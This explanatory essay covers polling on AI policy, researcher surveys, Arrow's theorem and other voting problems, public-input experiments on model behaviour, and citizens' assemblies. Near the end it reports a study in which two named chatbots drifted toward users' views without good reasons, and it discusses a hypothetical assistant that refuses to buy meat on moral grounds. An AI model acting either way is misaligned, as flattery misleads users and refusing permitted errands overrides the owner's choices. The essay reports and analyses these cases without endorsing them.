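The best evidence on how question wording affects answers comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that supports regulation. The survey offered voters pairs of policies and changed one option at a time. In one test, 57% chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was a data centre under no AI-specific rules. Only 38% chose the ban when the alternative was a data centre with required safeguards, which 47% chose. The results can differ without anyone changing their mind about data centres, because some voters preferred the ban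 to a data centre without AI-specific rules but preferred one with safeguards to the ban.

The institute found the same pattern for AI models. The table puts its results beside those of the other polls.

| Who answered | Position | Share in favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American likely voters, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | 82% |
| American adults, autumn 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is safe, or ever | 64% |
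| American likely voters, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, when the alternative is no regulation | 63% |
| British adults, early 2025 | A ban on developing smarter-than-human AI | 60% |
| American registered voters, September 2026 | Opposition to companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |
| American adults, autumn 2025 | No superhuman AI, ever | 30% |
| American likely voters, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI, when the alternative is mandatory safety standards | 21% |

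Most voters seem to prefer strict conditions on superintelligence to a ban, and a ban to unrestricted development. Those preferences fit nearly every row of this table, though a campaigner could use it to claim that four in five Americans want to stop superintelligence, and a lobbyist that only one in five do.

The AI Policy Institute's wording, however, favoured the option the institute preferred. It described the standards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, and the no-regulation option as leaving all responsibility with users. Respondents chose the standards by 78% to 8%. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a fairer question from August 2026, which gave a reason for each option. It offered strict regulation because of AI's risks or minimal regulation to promote innovation. Respondents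 still chose strict regulation, but by a smaller margin of 59% to 25%.

Questions about pace have given steadier results. In September 2026 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, which makes it more reliable than most online polls. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported almost the same share for too fast, 63%, but only 19% thought the pace was right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% weren't sure. Nearly everybody in the September poll gave an opinion, yet the share who thought the pace too fast was almost unchanged, so people who are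 relaxed about the pace may be less certain of their view than people who are worried.

The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of Australians say AI is moving too fast. The campaign also states in its summary that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, but its own figure is 46%.

Thinking that AI is moving too fast is different from wanting to slow it down. In Anthropic's survey, Americans picked the three measures they thought would best ensure AI benefits humanity. 47% chose making companies liable for harm and 44% chose prioritising safety over growth, but only 27% chose slowing development. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in the two or three months between this survey and Pew's poll. Many people who find the pace too fast probably care more about who pays when something goes wrong,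 or expect safety measures to slow development anyway. In a September 2026 CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of Americans in 2023 thought AI was developing too fast, while 72% in another poll that year preferred slowing it down to speeding it up. People who were content with the pace might well have chosen slowing down if they had to pick one of the two, which could explain some of the gap.

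Some respondents also agree with conflicting positions. In the 2025 survey, 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group. But they favoured heavily regulated development most, so at least 52% must have supported that too, and some must have supported both. The same survey asked whether various risks were good or bad reasons not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason. Perhaps they thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but some may have misread the question by overlooking the "not".

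Multiple-choice answers also miss how strongly people feel. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the pollsters say that many Americans hate AI "with a visceral passion". A politician may have more to fear from a fifth of voters who hate AI that much than from three-fifths who mildly prefer regulation.

### What researchers say

The 2017 and 2020 surveys of AGI projects recorded what builders had said in public. A University College London team instead surveyed individual researchers. The team emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted papers on AI and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024 (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

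Of these researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public in a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. The risks were greater according to 9% of researchers and 28% of the public. More of the public gave neither answer, which exaggerates the difference a little. Among people who did take a position, about 91% of researchers and 67% of the public thought the benefits at least matched the risks, which is still a large gap. The two groups differed even more on whether AI can do any good. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought it couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

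The two groups were much closer on harms, with the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. They may be closer still on training data. Between 43% and 47% of researchers, depending on where they worked, said companies should train models only on text and images whose creators have given permission. Only 37% of the British public said so in another poll, but a quarter didn't know. Leaving those people out, about half of each group wanted companies to get permission.

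The researchers surveyed may not be typical. The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses it analysed came from only 4.3% of those invited. The survey was only in English, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so it reflects the views of academics more than those of the people building the most capable models. The comparison is also between researchers from 92 countries and the British public, though the team found that British researchers didn't differ much from the rest.

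When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk, 4% named alignment and control, and 11% named malicious use. The team takes the low figure for existential risk as evidence that researchers see AI as a normal technology. The question can't show that, because someone who worries most about deepfakes may still think extinction is a serious possibility. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers for probabilities, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for treating researchers as forecasters. Both results can be right, because one survey measured researchers' main worry and the other measured how likely they thought such an outcome was.

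Many AI researchers also have mixed views of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, twice the share among the public, while 21% of the scientists were straightforwardly positive.

The evidence on whether researchers want AGI is thinner. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people in 2025. In it, 77% preferred designing AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to "the direct pursuit of AGI", and 23% chose AGI. The 77% don't necessarily oppose AGI, because someone who wants a safe AGI would find both options attractive. Some may also have thought that pursuing AGI was futile rather than wrong, since 76% of all respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce it. They might answer differently now that some developers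 say AGI has arrived.

In the London survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. The team didn't define AGI or ask whether researchers wanted it. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). Perhaps believing that AGI is coming makes both its benefits and its dangers feel more real. People who want AGI may also find it easier to believe in.

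These answers are from 2024, before much of the progress that has since alarmed people inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for tools to slow development, though people who sign statements aren't a random sample either. Few good surveys cover researchers at the leading developers, who have the most influence on the pace of AI.

### Agreement on uses, less on direction

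The public and researchers agree most about what AI should be used for. Researchers wanted more government funding for AI in healthcare and education and were much less keen on military AI. Healthcare and education also tied with jobs in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, and curing disease came first in Anthropic's. But Americans were divided about AI's impact on healthcare in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so some people who ranked cures first may doubt that they will get them.

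Military uses are harder to place in this comparison. The American government makes dominance an explicit aim, but *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that fewer than half of Americans think it highly important for AI policy to prioritise competing with China. About eight in ten say that of keeping AI under human control and of protecting workers. In the 2025 survey, though, 60% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop expert-level AI. More people seem to accept competition as a reason than would put it first. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), who surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI, write that researchers still know little about how people think about it.

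Human control is as popular an aim as curing disease, but people can mean different things by it, as they can by benefiting humanity. A superintelligence that obeyed one company's chief executive would be under human control. Yet 65% of Americans in the 2025 survey thought that giving so much power to whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to build it. Democrats and Republicans give human control similar priority, but 76% of Democrats and only 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. They also differ over how much weight to give to competition with other countries and to the environment.

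The public and researchers may disagree about who should choose AI's direction. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the London survey, found that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning that they would welcome people's views on how to use AI more than on what to research. Most researchers also think the technology industry has too big a role in setting the research agenda. When Bryson Gillette asked Americans who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, the most popular answers were scientific organisations and government regulators, rather than a direct vote. AI companies came fourth. Both groups would give scientists a large role, but the public seems to want independent scientists with the authority to refuse, while researchers mostly want the freedom to choose their own work.

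Disagreement over explanations could also affect the direction of AI development. NatCen, a British research organisation, found that the public cares more about being able to understand an AI's decisions than about their accuracy. On average, researchers care less about explanations than the public does. If the most capable models are also the hardest to explain, a public that insisted on explanations would want a different kind of AI from the one researchers are building, even for a use that both support, such as diagnosing cancer.

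These surveys are weakest at measuring how much of one good thing people would give up for another. Respondents can rate curing disease, protecting jobs and keeping control of AI as all very important without having to choose among them. Questions that force a choice between regulation and innovation come closer, but "innovation" is too vague to show respondents how many years they might wait for a treatment.

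A pollster could ask the public to choose between Ash's plan to release a medical AI now and Birch's plan to make it safer first. Asking different groups about a present risk of 1% or 5%, or a delay of one year or ten, would show where people switch sides, though only roughly, since small probabilities are hard to think about. The answers would at least help show whether the people who want cures and the people who want a slower pace are opponents, or mostly the same people, who haven't yet had to choose.

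## Whether different wishes can be combined into one direction

Even if a pollster knew exactly which trade-offs every voter would accept, the answers might not combine into one direction for AI. Each voter can rank priorities consistently while a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Social choice theory, a field shared by economists, philosophers and computer scientists, studies when this happens and what to do about it.

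### A vote over three priorities

Suppose a country has to choose the main aim of its AI policy from three options: curing disease (C), economic growth (G), and slower, safer development (S). Its voters rank them as follows.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | C | G | S |
| 33% | G | S | C |
| 32% | S | C | G |

If they vote on two options at a time, cures beat growth by 67% to 33%, and growth beats safety by 68% to 32%, but safety beats cures by 65% to 35%. Whatever the government chooses, about two-thirds of voters would prefer one of the other options. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785, and it can occur even when no one is confused or changes their mind.

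The outcome then depends on how the country votes. If people vote only for their first choice, cures win with 35%. If parliament votes in two rounds, the result depends on which pair it votes on first. If it starts with cures against growth, cures win that round and then lose to safety. If it starts with growth against safety, cures win in the end, and if it starts with safety against cures, growth wins. Whoever sets the order can pick the winner. A ministry or a developer that decides which questions to put to the public, and when, could have similar power.

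### What a list of favourites leaves out

Most polls about AI priorities couldn't detect such a cycle. If a pollster let these voters tick two options each, 67% would tick cures, 68% growth and 65% safety. If the 32% who rank safety first instead preferred cures to safety, they would still tick the same two boxes, so the results would be identical. But cures would then be the first choice of 67% of voters, and there would be no cycle.

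Anthropic's survey of Americans' top three hopes for AI has the same limitation, as does a Swiss survey of 734 people described in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Swiss respondents chose up to two priorities for national policy. Protecting personal data received 36.4% of the choices, ethical guidelines and transparency 21.8%, and preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI 21.3%. We can't tell from these figures how the people who chose data protection would decide between the other two. To find a cycle, a pollster would have to ask for full rankings or a choice between every pair of options.

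Nobody has shown that the public's priorities for AI form a cycle, and researchers who look for cycles in real elections have found few. Answers to the AI Policy Institute's questions about pairs of policies gave a consistent order, but those policies differ mainly in how strict they are. Cures, growth and safety differ in kind, so a cycle among them is more likely.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some better voting rule could always avoid the problem. In 1951 he proved that none can if it has to meet several conditions that each look reasonable. In their modern form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, there are five:

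- The rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- It always produces a collective ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever everyone else wants.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

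When two or more people rank three or more options, no rule for combining their rankings meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails the second, as the example shows.

The fifth condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the least obvious. Suppose the country instead gives each option two points for a first place and one for a second. For every 100 voters, cures get 102 points, growth 101 and safety 97. Now suppose six of the 35 voters who put cures first move growth from second place to last. Cures still have 102 points, but safety now has 103 and wins. The collective order of cures and safety has reversed, even though no voter has changed how they rank the two. Defenders of points systems reply that the reversal is sensible, because where people place growth is a clue to how strongly they prefer cures to safety.

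Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule that meets its other conditions can guarantee that cycles never occur, though a particular vote may not produce one. The theorem applies only to choices among three or more options. With two, majority voting meets all the conditions. A referendum on whether to ban superintelligence until it is safe would therefore have a clear result, although whoever wrote the question could leave out a third option that most people preferred to both. Even with three or more options, a rule can always respect a preference that everyone shares.

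The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that democracy is incoherent if it means government by the will of the people. Others think Arrow asked too much of a voting rule, and Arrow himself called his conditions value judgements. Riker's conclusion should make us suspicious of anyone who claims to know from one poll what "the public" wants from AI. But it doesn't justify leaving the decision to developers, because a company's directors can also have cyclical preferences as a group.

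### Ways round the theorem

Every way around the theorem gives up one of its conditions or changes the question. One way is to keep the group's firm preferences consistent but let it be inconsistent about which options it is undecided between. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that this leads to an oligarchy, a set of members who can each veto any collective preference they disagree with. If the oligarchy includes everyone, the rule is fair but can decide very little, as in negotiations where every government has a veto.

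Cycles disappear if people's preferences line up on a single scale. Suppose Congress must decide how long developers have to wait before using a new model to build the next one. Of its voters, 30% want no wait, 25% want 14 days, 25% want 60 days and 20% want 90 days, and everyone likes other waits less the further they are from their favourite. The median voter wants 14 days, and a majority prefers that to any other wait. It beats no wait by 70% to 30% and any longer wait with at least 55%. Voters also can't gain by exaggerating, because someone who wants 90 days would not move the median by asking for 900. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests using medians in this way to set the safety or fairness thresholds that an AI system must meet before deployment.

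Cures, growth and safety can't be put on such a scale. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2014) makes the same point about cyclic preferences in general. When three options lie on a line, nobody should rank the middle one last, but about a third of voters rank each of these three last. Even preferences about pace may not fit on a line. Someone might think a 14-day wait is useless paperwork and prefer either 90 days or no wait at all.

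Arrow's theorem covers rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose voters instead rate each option from 0 to 10, and everyone gives their first choice 10 and their last choice 0. Voters who rank cures first give growth 3, and those who rank safety first give cures 6. If voters who rank growth first give safety 8, safety wins with an average of 5.8, ahead of cures on 5.4. If they give safety 2, cures win and safety comes last with 3.9. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that used only rankings would give the same result, even though growth voters like safety much more in the first case.

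Arrow doubted that comparing such scores between people means anything. One voter may give an 8 to something they mildly like, while another gives it to something they desperately need. Voters can also exaggerate by giving a good second choice 0 to help their favourite. Still, a patient with a fatal disease seems to have more at stake than an investor hoping for a slightly better return, so it would be odd to ignore strength of preference entirely. But a government would need better evidence of that strength than a score people choose themselves.

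Groups can also bargain. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that a fair bargain maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. Suppose supporters of cures and supporters of safety must share 100 units of public computing power. Without a deal, the first group gets 40 units, the second gets 10, and the rest go unused. Nash's solution splits the 50 spare units equally, so the groups end up with 65 and 35. If each group would get 25 units without a deal, the solution would give each 50.

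The outcome of bargaining thus depends on what happens if nobody agrees. If nobody agrees about AI, developers keep building, so people who want a slower pace negotiate from a weak position. The vote over three priorities has a further problem, because any two groups form a majority and the group left out can try to break up their deal by offering one of them better terms.

**Dividing resources.** A ministry could split its research money among several priorities, such as 35% for medicine, 33% for productivity and 32% for safety. Social choice theorists call this portioning, and they have related methods for choosing several winners at once so that sizeable minorities get some of them. Bachmann and colleagues describe the usual standard of proportionality, under which a group with a given share of the people affected should influence at least that share of the decisions.

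Money can be divided much more easily than the pace of development, and the decision whether to build a superintelligence can't be divided at all. If only a third of developers slow down, the voters who wanted slower development may get almost nothing, rather than a third of what they wanted. Some of the growth money might even pay for the research they wanted to slow.

**Deliberation.** Discussion can change people's rankings, and it can help even if they still disagree afterwards. It may be enough for them to agree on what the disagreement is about, such as how much risk to accept for how much speed, because their preferences could then line up on a single scale. In 2013, Christian List and colleagues examined data from deliberative polls, in which random samples of citizens discuss an issue with briefing materials and experts. They found that preferences did move closer to a single scale,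 especially on issues people had not thought about much before. This is encouraging because many people have probably thought little about the pace of AI. But discussion can also raise a second question, such as who should own the technology, and two independent questions are enough to make cycles possible again.

### Public input into models

Developers and civil society groups have tried to turn public wishes into decisions about AI. Anthropic ran the best-known early experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. It built on constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its answers using a written list of principles. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on each other's, and Anthropic trained a model on those with broad support.

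That model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own list, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that it also performed at least as well overall, but objects that people who rejected the majority's principles would still be using a model governed by them. Anthropic had favoured principles that appealed to both of the main opinion groups it found among the participants, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. The model was for research, and the experiment's known effect on Anthropic's products was small. In 2024 the company added one principle from the experiment, about respecting the rights of disabled people, to the list it used to train Claude.

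In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that the teams ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants and difficulty combining views on polarising issues.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the results of a more direct exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to between 5 and 20 chatbot requests and gave their reasons. The requests were chosen because reasonable people might disagree about the best reply. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to its Model Spec and found that people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They agreed most about honesty and fairness and least about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy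 theories.

Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went through OpenAI's internal review. One adopted change, reproduced in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), clarified that a model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party. OpenAI turned down or postponed two popular proposals, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, which the company thought could enable large-scale manipulation. Many also wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said needed more work on safeguards.

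OpenAI had reasons for both decisions, and participants who looked at one reply at a time had little chance to consider mass manipulation. But OpenAI also decided which requests people saw, how to interpret their answers and which changes to accept, and it didn't ask participants whether they supported the final proposals. It was least likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly criticises a wider group of projects for taking participants' input but giving them no power over the final model.

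Both companies asked people how a model should behave, but not what AI should be for. Bachmann and colleagues think the public should have a say at every stage of development, starting with whether to build a system for a given use. They also point out that a system that ignores everyone passes one standard test of fairness, because it treats everyone equally. A better check is to compare what a system does with and without people's input, which shows whether they had any influence.

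The Collective Intelligence Project has instead tried to give the public influence through testing. In one exercise, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives produced 107 criteria for judging whether an AI is politically biased, and more than 70% agreed across political groups on what counts as bias. The project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, says its tests influenced how developers tuned models and planned releases, but doesn't name a specific change.

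### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies give a smaller number of people much more time. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered its survey, 177 were willing and able to give up four days, and organisers chose 40 of them by weighted lottery. The volunteers were more educated and less right-wing than the other respondents, which the lottery partly corrected. In November 2025 the 40 participants learned about AI, debated it without using it, and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, long-term research funding, help for people changing careers, and labels for work made by humans.

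Writing 20 proposals let them avoid some of the problem that the three-way vote illustrates, because they could ask for research, education and protection together. A government with a fixed budget might still have to rank the three. In late 2024, an Irish patients' organisation brought together a jury of 24 people to consider AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury wanted strong legislation to ensure ethical use.

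There is no clear evidence that either group has changed a law. Neither had an official mandate, and the Swiss participants presented their proposals "in the hope that they will be well received". In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee repeated its first report's recommendation for a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ireland has shown how much an official mandate can matter. Its parliament set up an assembly that considered abortion in 2016 and 2017. The government put the question to a referendum in 2018, and voters removed the constitutional ban. An assembly on AI could have similar influence if a parliament promised in advance to vote on its proposals.

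### Who decides how to decide

Even if a parliament did make that promise, it would still be an open question whether a fair procedure justifies imposing the result on people who think it is wrong. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines this question for the values that developers build into AI. If we could show which values were correct, that would justify choosing them. But reasonable people disagree about which values are correct, and even about whether there are correct answers, so supporters of democratic procedures hope to justify the choice by giving everyone affected a say in it.

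One argument for combining people's wishes is that democratic decisions tend to be better. People usually know more than experts about what is good for them, although they sometimes vote against their own interests. Besides his paradox, Condorcet showed that a majority can be right more often than its individual members. If 101 people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each has a 55% chance of getting it right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each person has only a 45% chance, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. Real voters also read the same news, so their votes are not fully independent, and a choice between cures and safety may not have a right answer.

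The other argument is that without a democratic decision, whoever chooses an AI's values coerces everyone else. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for moral reasons. This doesn't coerce its owner if he can easily use another assistant or go to the shop himself, but it might if everybody had to shop through the same AI. They conclude that preventing monopolies could solve much of the problem without a vote. That works for how an assistant behaves, but less well for the direction of AI as a whole, because once superintelligence exists, nobody can opt out of living with it.

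Steingrüber and Baum's most difficult objection is that democratic procedures need justifying too. A free and equal vote already assumes that everyone should count equally, which some people reject. In the vote over three priorities, supporters of cures would favour counting first choices, while supporters of safety would want the first vote to be between cures and growth. The country could vote on which procedure to use, but it would need a procedure for that vote as well. They warn that if people instead accept only what everyone can agree on, the remaining principles may be too weak to govern an AI.

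In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron replies that people who disagree about justice still need to act together, and that majority voting respects them by giving each person's view the same weight. On his account, a vote has authority because of how it treats people, even if it doesn't find the right answer. This doesn't end the regress, because someone can also reject equal respect. Equal respect among voters also doesn't guarantee a just result, since a majority can vote to oppress a minority.

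But the regress affects every way of deciding, including leaving the choice to experts or to a company's directors. Experts could use a formula that some philosophers propose, which weighs rival moral theories by how plausible they are, but someone would have to justify the formula. Since we can't expect to find a procedure that nobody could reasonably reject, a more useful test is whether a procedure is easier to defend to the people who lose than the one it would replace. A public vote with protected rights and a date for reconsidering the result usually passes this test when the alternative is a private decision by a developer. Steingrüber and Baum themselves suggest combining expert judgement with public participation and safeguards against monopoly.

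### Keeping disagreement visible

If no procedure can turn conflicting wishes into a single will, it may be misleading to present any procedure's result as one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses what people in an international dataset want from chatbots and concludes that the idea of a single model aligned with everyone rests on an "illusion of consensus". Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that a single moderate answer can hide groups with incompatible values. For example, if half the public wants no wait between models and half wants 90 days, the average of 45 days describes nobody's view.

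Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that hiding disagreement also makes AI systems worse. Developers often pay several people to label whether a comment is abusive and keep only the majority's answer. The majority may then outvote the few who understand a dialect or recognise a coded insult, and some models trained this way have wrongly marked African American English as toxic or missed homophobic abuse. Disagreement in such cases is evidence that the majority has overlooked something. Fazelpour and Fleisher don't think all disagreement is useful, and they want developers to record the kinds relevant to a task.

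A model can also hide disagreement from its users by agreeing with each of them. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a model might express a wide range of views across all its conversations while each person hears only their own. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence and someone who wants it next year could both come away thinking theirs was the sensible view. In a small test, the researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to shift towards the user's view on contested questions without giving good reasons. The researchers want models to acknowledge other reasonable views and to change position because of an argument, not because the user insists. They also admit that people will disagree about which changes of position are principled.

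Showing disagreement has drawbacks. A company that wants to avoid regulation can point to a few dissenters as a reason to wait, and a chatbot that presents five views on every question would be tiresome and sometimes misleading. A government has to choose a policy even when voters are divided, but it can still publish the disagreement, as courts do when they print dissenting opinions alongside a binding judgement. If the country in the example chose cures, it could report that 65% of voters preferred safety to cures and explain why it chose cures anyway. Supporters of safety would then know that they had lost because of the voting rule used rather than a lack of support, and they would have good grounds to ask for another vote when the facts changed.
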